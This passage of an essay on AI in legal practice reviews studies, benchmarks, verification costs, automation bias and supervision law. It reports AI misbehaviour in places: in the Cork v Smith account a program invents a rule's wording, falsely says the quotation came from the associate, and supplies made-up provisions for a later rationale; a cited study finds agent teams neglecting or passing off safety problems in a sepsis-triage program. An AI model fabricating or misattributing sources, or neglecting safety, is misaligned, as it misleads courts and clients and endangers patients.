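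The lawyers saved little time. La Gaceta puts the early saving at about ten minutes on a task that otherwise took 112 minutes, according to the lawyers' own reports. By ninety days, the data no longer clearly showed any saving. The GPT-4 trial found nearly the reverse, with students gaining speed but not much quality. The lawyers may have spent the time they saved improving the draft, which would be good for clients but not lower their bills.

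Google paid for the experiment and already sent patent work to the participating firms. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every stage, and those who stayed may have been the ones who found the tool useful. Patent drafting is also unusually self-contained, because the lawyer has an invention to describe in a known form. But the participants were practitioners doing their own kind of work, so the experiment is better evidence about law firms than any of the student trials.

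### AI answers compared with lawyers' own

These trials all measure what a person and an AI tool produce together. To study AI alone, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen American professors of contract law for *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*. The professors wrote questions like those first-year students bring to office hours, and the researchers selected 40. The questions cover what a ruling or doctrine says, how the law applies to a short set of facts, and what the law should be.

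Each professor answered some of the questions, and so did two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. NotebookLM had access to the professors' shared textbook. The professors then read anonymous pairs of answers and chose the one they would rather give to a student. In 2,918 comparisons, they preferred the AI answers to the professors' answers about 75% of the time. All sixteen professors preferred the AI answers overall, the most sceptical by 56% to 44%. The best professor ranked between the two systems.

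Gemini won 77% of comparisons on questions about particular cases or code provisions and 74% on hypotheticals, which require judgement to apply the law to new facts. The small difference suggests that AI is good at more than looking things up. The professors also agreed with one another more than a shared liking for AI answers would explain, and they agreed most on the policy questions. They seem to have been applying a common standard of good legal reasoning, and the AI met it more often than their colleagues did.

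Readers can also prefer an answer for its polish. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* says the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure. They also tried to predict the winners from features such as clarity, length and confidence of tone alone. The AI won more often than predicted, so style explains at most part of its lead, unless the professors were responding to polish that the researchers did not measure.

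The judges could also flag an answer as harmful, meaning likely to mislead a student or hinder learning. They flagged 3.53% of AI answers and 12.06% of the professors' answers. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so at least one professor was flagged less often than either system. This measure misses any mistake that the judge also believes.

Because expert time is scarce, Salinas and colleagues used another model, Llama-4 Maverick, to judge nine more systems. They first checked that its choices matched the professors' majority about as well as those of the best-matching professor. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every system beat the professors' average. Oddly, the two systems with access to the textbook ranked below plain Gemini 2.5 Pro, which a commercial developer had used to build one of them. The model's training probably covered first-year contract law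 well enough that adding long extracts only makes its answers worse.

Only sixteen of the sixty professors who taught from that textbook took part, and they may have answered less carefully than they would have advised a client. A more serious limit is that the questions were supplied ready-made, so the study did not test whether AI can frame the question or think to ask for facts such as the furniture company manager's emails.

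Contract drafting is closer to what clients pay for. *Benchmarking Humans & AI in Contract Drafting*, a September 2025 study by LegalBenchmarks.ai, as described by Legal Tech Monitor, compared 13 AI tools with in-house commercial lawyers who had an average of ten years' experience. Practising lawyers contributed the 30 drafting tasks. The in-house lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, and the AI tools 57% on average. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 73.3% and the best lawyer 70%, a difference of one draft out of 30.

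The lawyers and the AI tools made different kinds of mistake, which the averages don't show. When one task called for a 10% penalty clause, every tool copied the figure correctly, but one lawyer typed 9%. On tasks with a high legal risk, such as a penalty that a New York court might refuse to enforce, the specialised legal tools gave an explicit warning in 83% of drafts and the general ones in 55%. The lawyers gave none, though a lawyer might well raise such a doubt by phone, which the comparison would not have counted. The lawyers were better at understanding what the client wanted, avoiding unnecessary concessions to the other side, and combining several sources. When one task gave a company's details in a screenshot, only a human lawyer copied them out in full.

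### Long tasks done by agents

Those drafting tasks took a lawyer about thirteen minutes each. In 2026 researchers began testing agents on work that takes hours and marking it much more strictly. For *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising American attorneys write 413 research questions, each with a model answer and a list of required points. An agent has up to three hours to search the web and a database of rulings. Its answer counts as correct only if it contains every required point and its citations lead to the authorities it names.

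The best of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions correctly by this standard, and GPT-5.5 answered 40.0%. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 85.4%. Much of the gap between the two measures came from substantive omissions. Across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the points the attorneys weighted most heavily, which include the central legal conclusion.

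Every model did worse on questions that required reconciling multiple or conflicting authorities. The average success rate was 20.4% on those questions and 29.9% on the rest. The furniture company's partner faces this type of question if rulings conflict on what a friendly reply means. Average success also varied by area of law; it was 44.2% in health law and 14.9% in family law.

Agents that took more turns were not more accurate. Kimi K2.6 averaged almost 100 turns per question and got 15.5% right, while Opus 4.8 took about 12 turns, the fewest of any model. A partner therefore learns little about the quality of an answer from the length of the agent's log. Access to sources did matter, since Opus 4.8 fell to 8.7% when it had to answer from memory. A better collection of sources helps further. Mint reports that Astra for Law scored 54% on a private set of 200 of these questions in September,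 while GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search scored 38.7%.

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark tests whole pieces of legal work rather than research questions. In one example, the agent receives a target company's contracts and an internal memo, and must report which contracts restrict a change of ownership or a transfer to someone else. *Parthenon Law* (2026) reports that the typical matter in the public version has seven source documents and 57 marking criteria, and that an agent completes the matter only if it meets all the criteria. Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results* reports that when Harvey first ran a private set of such tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most, at 7.1%, and GPT-5.5 completed 2.1%.

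Two organisations now run updated versions of the Harvey LAB benchmark on 120 private tasks, but they use different rules, so their scores are not comparable. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, Astra for Law 6.2 ranks first, completing 20.8% of tasks and meeting 94.4% of criteria. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which covers 44 models, Gemini 4 Argon ranks first, completing 27.1% of tasks and meeting 96.3% of criteria, at an average of 29 minutes and $10.55 per task.

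The gap between those two kinds of score is wide mostly because an agent must meet every criterion to complete a task. Suppose a task has 57 criteria and an agent has a 94.4% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will miss about three on average, and it will meet all 57 only 0.944^57 of the time, or about 4%. Astra for Law does better than that partly because its misses tend to be concentrated in the same tasks. An agent with independent errors would need to meet 98.8% of the criteria to complete half of all tasks. An agent that scores 20.8% therefore typically produces a report that is nearly complete but usually lacks something an expert thought necessary.

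None of these leaderboards includes human lawyers. An associate's first draft might also miss three points out of 57, and a partner would hardly call it a failure. The tests also contain mistakes. Vals AI notes that Harvey has since removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met.

Small gains on individual criteria can add up to many more finished tasks. In June, *Parthenon Law* argued that stronger models were meeting more criteria without completing more matters, and found that the best existing set-up completed 11.8%. Later results count against that argument. On Artificial Analysis's test, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, met 90.6% of criteria and completed 8.6% of tasks. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, met 93.8% and completed 15.0%, for less than half the cost. Vals AI found a similar rise in completed tasks between the same two models, from 7.1% to 16.3%.

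Artificial Analysis also gives no credit for a task if the work contains a material hallucination, one that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of criteria, more than Astra for Law, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and so completed only 8.9% of tasks. Astra for Law averaged 0.03, or about one in every 33 tasks. A lawyer reviewing Muse Spark's work should expect to find something false in most reports, whereas a lawyer reviewing Astra for Law's could read thirty reports without finding anything invented and would mainly need to look for omissions.

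AI models mark the answers in all three tests. Drozdov and colleagues found that their model reached the same verdict as a majority of three attorneys on 86.7% of complete answers, about as often as the attorneys agreed among themselves. But the marks, whether from a model or an attorney, don't measure what happens after a document is sent. A notice to the furniture supplier could meet every criterion and still lead the supplier to stop deliveries before the rival is ready. Drozdov and colleagues left out strategy, negotiation and advice under uncertainty because these have no single answer to mark against.

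### Whether a lawyer's review still improves the work

To find out whether a lawyer's review improves AI's legal work, researchers would have to score the work before and after the review. None of the studies so far has done this.

| Study | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, students | Yes | No | Yes |
| Schwarcz and colleagues, students | Yes | No | Yes |
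| Autor's trial, patent lawyers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Salinas and colleagues, professors | Yes | Yes | No |
| LegalBenchmarks.ai, in-house lawyers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drozdov and colleagues, agents | No | Yes | No |
| Harvey's benchmark, agents | No | Yes | No |

No row of the table has a "yes" in both of the last two columns. The trials with students and patent lawyers show that AI improves a person's work. They don't show that the combination is best, although people often cite them as proof of this, because the results would have been the same if the AI's unedited draft had been better still. Drozdov and colleagues list work with a human in the loop among the topics for future research.

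Surveys can't establish how well AI does legal work, alone or with a lawyer. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* (2026) reports on a poll by the recruitment firm Paragon, in which 67% of more than 250 legal professionals said they had had to override or correct AI output. That figure would include someone who had only once fixed a date in a letter, and it doesn't show how often the corrected version was better.

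The pattern of mistakes suggests, indirectly, that review probably helps most when the lawyer knows something the AI does not. Where humans did better in the contract-drafting comparison, it was largely because they understood what the client meant, which points were worth holding, or what the screenshot said. Better models have surely narrowed the gap in reading screenshots, which is a technical skill, but they still cannot allow for a fact about the client that nobody has told them.

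A lawyer's review could greatly improve results on long research and document tasks, because so many AI answers are nearly right. A reviewer who found the three points missing from a typical agent's report would make a failed report complete. But she might not find them, and checking citations, the most common kind of check, would not be enough. In Drozdov and colleagues' test, about 73% of all answers failed, but only 4.3% contained every required point and failed only on a citation. A lawyer who corrected only the citations would have rescued about one failed answer in seventeen. She would do better to work out what the answer should contain before reading it, and to read the rulings herself when they conflict, since every model was weakest on conflicting rulings.

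For short questions of settled law and routine clauses, the case for rewriting the AI's text is weak. When professors of the subject prefer the AI's answer to a colleague's three times out of four, a colleague who edits it towards her own version will often make it worse by their standards. Lawyers also disagree a good deal about what is right. The attorneys who helped to validate Drozdov and colleagues' marking agreed on about 83% of individual points, so a reviewer will make some corrections that another reviewer would reverse. Combining two good pieces of work can also produce a worse one. National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?* describes a 2026 trial in which law students who had written strong memos often made them worse by revising them with AI. Nobody has yet run the same experiment with lawyers revising an AI's strong memo.

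## Checking AI work: what it costs and why errors get through

To find the errors in an AI draft, a lawyer has to compare it with the original sources, which takes up some of the time she hoped to save. Checking only whether the draft sounds plausible will not expose an invented ruling, because language models are good at writing plausible ones.

### A brief with forty citations

Suppose an AI system drafts a legal brief with 40 citations, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so the brief has about a 55% chance of containing at least one wrong citation.

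A reviewer who catches 90% of errors cuts the chance that any one citation is wrong to 0.2%, and the chance that the brief contains an error to about 8%. A second reviewer who checks equally well and independently would cut the chance of an error in the brief to about 0.8%.

It is hard to make the two reviews independent, though. The second reviewer usually knows that a colleague has already checked the brief, so she may skim it. If she catches only 20% of the remaining errors, the chance that one survives is still about 6%. The first reviewer may also ease off, expecting someone else to look later. If each catches only half of the errors that reach them, an error survives in about 18% of briefs, more than twice as many as with one careful reviewer.

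| Who checks | Chance that an error survives |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 55% |
| One reviewer who catches 90% | 8% |
| Two independent reviewers who each catch 90% | 0.8% |
| A careful reviewer, then a skimmer who catches 20% | 6% |
| Two reviewers who rely on each other and each catch 50% | 18% |

Two diligent reviewers can miss the same errors. If both confirm that every cited ruling exists but neither reads the rulings, neither will notice if a real ruling is cited for a point it does not support.

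The example also assumes that errors occur at random. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that hallucinations are a foreseeable engineering risk, not a random glitch. If they cluster, say around obscure rulings, then fewer briefs contain errors than the example suggests, but those that do tend to contain several. A reviewer who finds one invented ruling should therefore distrust the other 39 citations, not just delete that one.

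Whether 2% is realistic depends on the model. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o models of mid-2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1, the newest model they tested. At GPT-5.1's rate, 93% of forty-citation briefs would contain at least one hallucinated citation. These figures leave out subtler mistakes, because Liu and colleagues counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or the reference belonged to a different case.

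Newer models have probably made the earlier finding that hallucination rates were no longer consistently falling out of date. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by Nature, in which the latest models almost never cited a nonexistent academic source. Legal rulings may be harder to cite correctly, but Astra for Law's very low rate of material hallucinations in Artificial Analysis's test suggests similar progress in law. A lawyer using one of the best current tools probably faces a rate of invented citations well below 2%, though the rate may be much higher with an older free model.

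### When checking cancels the gain

Delegating to AI saves time only if instructing it and checking its work take less time than doing the work oneself. Suppose the lawyer would need ten hours to write the brief herself and half an hour to instruct the AI. She can then spend up to nine and a half hours checking, or about 14 minutes per citation, before delegating takes longer than writing the brief herself.

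Confirming that a ruling exists and contains the quoted words might take five minutes. At that pace, she checks all 40 citations in three hours and twenty minutes and saves more than six hours. Reading enough of each ruling to be sure it supports the argument might take 15 minutes, or ten hours for all 40. She would then have finished sooner by writing the brief herself.

The same figures show when a second check is worthwhile. The first five-minute check of every citation lowers the chance of a surviving error by about 48 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if an error would lose the firm more than about seven hours of work. An independent second check takes as long but lowers the chance by only another seven points, so it is worthwhile only if an error would lose the firm more than about 48 hours. A false statement to a court could easily do that, but a wrong reference in an internal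 note rarely would.

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that people greatly overestimate AI's value to lawyers because they underestimate the cost of checking its output. In the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj hypothesises that any efficiency gain will be met by a correspondingly greater cost of verification, often leaving negligible net value. The more an output matters, the more a lawyer needs to verify it, so the gain disappears where it would have been worth most. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* reports that Yuvaraj does not expect automated checking to solve this, because the checking system may be as detached from reality and as opaque as the AI it checks.

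The argument depends heavily on the word "correspondingly". Looking up 40 rulings takes the same time however quickly the draft was written, so a faster tool need not mean slower checking. Checking might still slow down as drafting speeds up because, according to Liu and colleagues, newer models put more citations into each document and choose less familiar cases, which are harder to verify. But a lawyer can ask for fewer citations. Comparing hours also leaves out quality. In Autor's trial, the patent lawyers' time saving had faded by ninety days, as Yuvaraj might have predicted, but their drafts were still better.

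Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that lawyers already verify everything, including junior memos and expert reports, so AI creates no new duty. It argues that starting from a decent draft saves time because editing is faster than writing. It adds that many litigators copy citations from older documents without ever reading the rulings. In the comments, a lawyer with more than thirty years of practice objected that searching for a ruling that does not exist can take a long time, and that conventional research never creates this problem because it leads to real rulings.

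The objection is sound for court research done with a tool that invents cases, but it matters much less for a contract clause, which a lawyer can judge by reading it. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly describes the burden of verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. Slaw faults Yuvaraj for offering no time-and-motion evidence, but it also gives no evidence of how long proper checking takes.

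Lawyers can reduce the work of checking by matching it to the risk. A lawyer could verify every citation in a court filing but only a sample in a routine internal summary. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 allows less verification when earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer who cannot run such a test has no basis for checking less. A tool may do well on one task and badly on another that looks similar, and its performance can change even when the version name stays the same.

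Testing an AI tool's citations is feasible but takes many hours. A firm that checks 300 randomly chosen citations and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because a tool with a 1% error rate would produce 300 correct citations in a row only about 5% of the time. At five minutes per citation, this takes 25 hours. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 citations without an error, or 250 hours, and the firm has to start again when the model changes. A vendor or a group of firms could share that work. A lawyer practising alone with 40 citations to check would spend less time verifying each one than testing the tool.

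### Why attention falls as errors become rarer

If the chance of a wrong citation falls from 2% to 0.1%, only about one forty-citation brief in 25 contains an error before anyone checks it. A partner who reviews one brief a week would typically go about six months between errors, and during that time checking would seem to her like wasted effort.

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

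Fewer errors can get through when errors are rarer, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. In 1,000 images, a 7% miss rate on 500 tools leaves 35 undetected, while a 30% miss rate on ten tools leaves three. Similarly, if citation errors in the brief fall to 0.1% and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 90% to 50%, the share of briefs with an undetected error falls from 8% to about 2%. The danger is that the reviewer also relaxes about mistakes that have not become rare. A partner who has seen only accurate citations for six months may stop asking what a memo leaves out, even though substantive omissions were much more common than bad citations in Drozdov and colleagues' test.

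Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put students in charge of a simulated flight with accurate instruments. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually, but not always, right. They missed about 41% of the events that the aid failed to point out, while students without the aid missed only 3% of the same events.

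In a later experiment by the same group, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), pairs working together were as likely as individuals to miss what the aid failed to flag and to follow it when it was wrong. This result is directly relevant to the two-reviewer calculation.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting an AI system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), radiologists classified breast scans with the help of suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The least experienced classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

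None of these participants was a lawyer, and their tasks differ from legal review in ways that could matter. Unlike a pilot, who has seconds to react, a lawyer can stop and open the source. But a partner who approves drafts between phone calls is also dividing her attention. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people overlooked the failures of a consistently reliable system when they had other tasks to do at the same time, but not when watching it was their only job.

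A firm could test its reviewers by planting a few false citations in drafts and counting how many they catch, as airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of bags. Planting errors also makes them less rare, which should keep reviewers alert. The firm would need a reliable way to remove the planted errors before any draft went out.

### *Cork v Smith*

In a 2026 English case, two qualified reviewers let through an error that either could have found in minutes. When an insolvency practitioner, who manages the affairs of failed companies, moves to a new firm, the court can transfer all their cases in a single order. Applications for these orders are usually unopposed, and a judge normally decides them without a hearing. In March 2026 the law firm Pinsent Masons applied for such an order and also asked the court to release the outgoing practitioner from liability. The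 judge later described what happened in his ruling in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026).

On 20 March he asked what power the court had to order a release, since the legislation gave no express power for liquidations. A junior associate put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting. Its first answer relied on a rule that concerns the inspection of court files. The associate suggested rule 12.37 instead, and the program replied that paragraph 5 expressly covered release. When the associate asked for the exact words, the program produced a paragraph in the style of the insolvency rules and warned the associate to verify it on the government's legislation website. Nothing in the evidence suggests that the associate did so.

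The associate emailed the paragraph to a senior associate that day without mentioning AI. The senior associate had once looked for such a power and found none, but she thought her colleague had found something she had missed. On 30 March the program drafted a letter to the court that presented the invented paragraph as the text of the rule. The partner in charge assumed the quotation was accurate and replied that the documents looked "good to go". An hour later the senior associate approved the letter after a cursory look, because the partner had already checked it.

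The junior associate then asked the program for the wording once more. It again recommended checking it, tried and failed to find the rule, and then wrongly said the quotation had come from the associate's own message. The associate called the passage a paraphrase. The program strongly recommended quoting the real rule, which would take a few minutes to look up. Nine minutes later the associate sent the letter. The associate had removed the quotation marks but left the passage in italics after the words "which provides as follows".

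The judge was surprised to learn of such a clear rule, so he looked it up. Paragraph 5 deals with who may apply for a transfer and has nothing to do with release. On 14 April the court asked the firm where the quoted words came from.

The associate also put this question to the program, which first attributed the words to a different paragraph. After the associate pasted in the whole rule, the program correctly answered that the words did not appear in it, and that the honest response was to admit this and withdraw the claim. The associate instead asked the program to add a reason for having cited the rule.

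Meanwhile the senior associate asked her colleague where the text had come from and said that if it was a summary, the letter should say so. The junior associate confirmed that it was. The senior associate believed the summary was based on real research, so she replied that the letter should describe a "summary conclusion drawn from X Y and Z". The junior associate pasted her message into the program, which filled in provisions for X, Y and Z. Its output also included advice to make sure that the explanation reflected how the lawyers had really arrived at the wording. The senior associate approved this second letter, and the partner did not see it.

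Mullen could not accept the explanation. He described the second letter as mainly a rationale constructed afterwards and only partly a product of hallucination. He called for witness statements and held a hearing on 18 May. By then, the firm had produced 59 pages of the associate's conversations with the program. Neither supervisor had known AI was involved in the letters. The senior associate knew her colleague sometimes used it, but said she had been unaware of hallucinations.

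The judge accepted that neither supervisor had intended to mislead the court, but held that both should have checked the quotation. His ruling of 22 May served as a public admonishment of them and the firm. Pinsent Masons had already reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. The judge considered contempt proceedings against the junior associate, whom he did not name, but thought them disproportionate and left the question of honesty to the regulator. He added that if the firm had explained the first error frankly and apologised, he might have done no more than make sure the clients did not bear the cost.

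Yuvaraj's argument does not explain this failure, because opening the rule to verify the quotation would have taken far less time than the associate spent questioning the program. The program's repeated warnings made no difference. If the firm had required a copy of the source with every quotation, the senior associate would have seen the real paragraph 5, or that there was none, before the first letter went out.

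Other courts have seen the same problem of reviewers relying on one another. In December 2025 a judge in Illinois sanctioned a law firm $50,000 and one of its lawyers $10,000 over a filing that several partners had worked on or reviewed. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility, and he avoided the $3,000 sanctions that the other two received. Courts also differ in how they divide blame between lawyer and firm. *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the judge in a separate Delaware case fined only the lawyer.

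### What the count of court cases measures

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known database of such incidents. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, up from 1,455 in mid-May. But the number of new cases per quarter is falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and does not regard the total as very high. The latest figures may still rise as he finds decisions he has missed, but the fall began well before the unfinished quarter.

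None of these numbers is an error rate. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. An error therefore enters the database only if someone files it, an opponent or judge notices it, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of that decision. If each of the last three stages let through half of the errors that reached it, the database would contain one in eight filed errors. Nobody knows the true proportions, or how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Coverage also varies by country and is particularly strong for the United States, where court information is easier to obtain.

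The British figures have similar limits. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 entries in October. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally puts 64% of them in a category for litigants in person (people who conduct their own cases without a lawyer) and 18% in one for lawyers and their teams. The difference doesn't establish that litigants in person are more careless, because they may file more AI-drafted documents, or judges may check their filings more closely. Lee warns against comparing the groups, and his list includes suspected and disputed cases.

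To estimate the real rate of hallucinated citations, researchers would have to sample documents whether or not anyone had complained about them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers this way. It conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone, and moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of such errors. Researchers could audit court filings in a similar way where the filings are public.

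Contracts and private advice are harder to audit, and they have no opponent with a reason to expose mistakes. If the furniture company's lawyer wrongly advises it to put up with late deliveries for another fourteen months, no court will test that advice. The other side does read a contract, but a supplier who notices that a clause accidentally favours suppliers has good reason to keep quiet. Even in *Cork v Smith*, the judge stressed that the court was particularly exposed because there was no opposing party to point out the error.

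People who take legal advice straight from AI may have no one to review it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 accounts in which Reddit users described using AI for legal problems. A minority compared answers from several models or asked other users what they thought before acting. Far more did not mention checking the answers, though some of these users may have done so without saying it. Few errors in such advice would appear in a database of court decisions.

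### AI systems that check AI work

Software can do part of the checking. The simplest tools look up each citation in a database and report whether the ruling exists, which is quick and does not depend on anyone's attention. Checking by software whether a ruling supports the argument requires a language model to read both.

Liu and colleagues tested how well models catch citation errors, using 1,300 excerpts that contained 4,499 citations, about a quarter of them wrong. Most of the excerpts came from real appeal briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers inserted errors into them. The best system, a GPT-5 agent with access to legal databases, caught 84.4% of the errors. It caught 95.2% of misquotations, even though the researchers had changed only a word or two in each. But it missed about one in six misstatements of what a ruling said and nearly half of the wrong page references.

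The agent's false alarms were a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues report an F1 score of 55.0%, a measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct. With a catch rate of 84.4%, that score implies that only about 41% of the agent's warnings were correct. The share would be even lower in a real brief, where far fewer than a quarter of the citations would be wrong. A lawyer who keeps checking flagged citations and finding them correct will soon start dismissing the warnings. GPT-5 is now more than a year old and newer models should do better, but a checker for legal work needs a low false alarm rate as much as a high catch rate.

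Even the best agents sometimes failed because they could not easily obtain rulings or page numbers, which are often available only in commercial databases. In *Cork v Smith*, the program that had invented the text repeated it when asked again, but correctly reported that the words did not exist as soon as the associate gave it the actual rule. Yuvaraj's doubt about automated checking is therefore justified for a model that checks from memory, but much weaker for one that compares a quotation with an official text.

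The checker should also differ from the drafter. If one model writes a brief and a copy of it reviews the result, both may make the same mistake about a ruling, so the review adds little independent checking. Another reason to use a different checker is that, according to the analysis UA.News describes, newer models favour their own writing over that of people and other models more strongly than older ones did.

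Adding more agents does not solve this. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed the other eight. In one experiment, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

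The teams gave up much more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, team-built programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and five points or less for the remaining two. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the whole program was safe, and when they noticed a problem, they more often ignored it or treated it as another agent's job.

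Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable approach was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with the power to change any part of the program.

These were software and consulting tasks, so the size of the effect may be quite different in law. But a legal workflow that splits research, chronology and drafting between agents gives each one a similarly narrow job, as in the earlier example of the furniture company's misfiled emails. A firm using such a team should make one agent responsible for checking the finished letter against the whole file.

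## Who answers for the work: the rules on supervision

In both England and the United States, a licensed lawyer answers for the work, whoever or whatever produced it. A firm can have an AI agent check a finished letter, but it cannot make the agent answer to a court or regulator if the letter is wrong. The rules vary more on whether the lawyer must first approve each step, read every source, or only set up a sound process and check a sample of the results.

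### *Mazur* and the unlicensed employee

The leading English ruling on supervision came from a case in which the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys sued Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart for unpaid legal bills. Another firm brought the claim on its behalf, and Mazur and Stuart objected that the employee handling it there was not authorised to conduct litigation. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, an unauthorised person who "carries on" the conduct of litigation commits a crime and is in contempt of court.

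In 2025 the High Court held that such an employee may support a solicitor who is conducting litigation but may not conduct it, even under supervision. The Law Society and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which licenses and disciplines solicitors, had both argued for this distinction. On appeal, the Law Society said that a clerk could prepare a claim form but could not issue it until a solicitor had approved that particular document, even if the deadline for suing was about to pass and the clerk could not reach a solicitor. Many firms issued routine claims without such approval, so on this view they may have been committing crimes for years. The SRA then accepted an exception for simple claims under rigorous controls, and the Law Society adopted it.

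On 31 March 2026, in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026), the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's decision. Sir Colin Birss divided the statutory phrase in two. The "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, such as issuing a claim form. To "carry on" that conduct means to direct and control the tasks and take responsibility for them. An unauthorised employee may therefore perform any of the tasks for and on behalf of an authorised person who keeps the responsibility. In law, the authorised person, not the employee, is then carrying on the litigation.

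Delegation still requires proper direction, management, supervision and control, and the court left the details to regulators. A solicitor will need to approve some work in advance. For routine work, regular meetings and checks on a sample of the employee's files may be enough. In *Mazur*, the solicitor in charge regularly discussed individual cases with the employee and met him every month.

Lady Justice Andrews agreed but cautioned that the question is whether the employee is "in truth acting on behalf of" the authorised person. If not, the employee commits an offence, regardless of whose name is on the file.

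In April, Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) warned that without proper supervision, both the solicitor and the employee running the case would be committing an offence. The Court of Appeal's wording at the time gave this reading some support. Its press summary, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), describes delegation as lawful "provided" the authorised person makes appropriate arrangements for supervision. The court has since revised the ruling, which now requires those arrangements "as a matter of regulation". A solicitor who supervises badly but remains in charge of the case therefore seems to risk professional discipline rather than prosecution. If she only lends her name to the case, the employee running it may still be committing a crime.

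### Whether an AI system is a delegate

*Mazur* concerned what people may do on a solicitor's behalf. A court could extend it to AI by treating the system as a delegate that the solicitor must direct and supervise, like a paralegal. Or it could treat the system as a tool, like a word processor, in which case the solicitor is doing the task herself.

For the purposes of the criminal offence, AI must be treated as a tool. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice to the profession, points out that AI has no separate legal personality, so it can neither commit a crime nor take on responsibility. Whether there is an offence therefore depends on what the people around it did. Suppose the furniture company ends its contract and sues the supplier for its losses. If an AI agent completes the claim form and a paralegal issues it, the paralegal is the delegate, and *Mazur* applies to her as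 usual. If the agent issues the form automatically, the solicitor who set it up has probably issued the claim herself.

The position is different if the company has no solicitor. People may conduct their own litigation, but they cannot delegate that right to an unauthorised person. Birss discussed an earlier case, *Ndole*, in which a consultancy served a claim form for a company that was representing itself. A postal worker may deliver a claim form because delivery is mechanical, but the consultancy had taken responsibility for serving it, which only an authorised person may do. A business whose software decides when and how to issue its customers' claims could be in the consultancy's position. The court would ask what responsibility the business had assumed, so calling the software a tool would not help.

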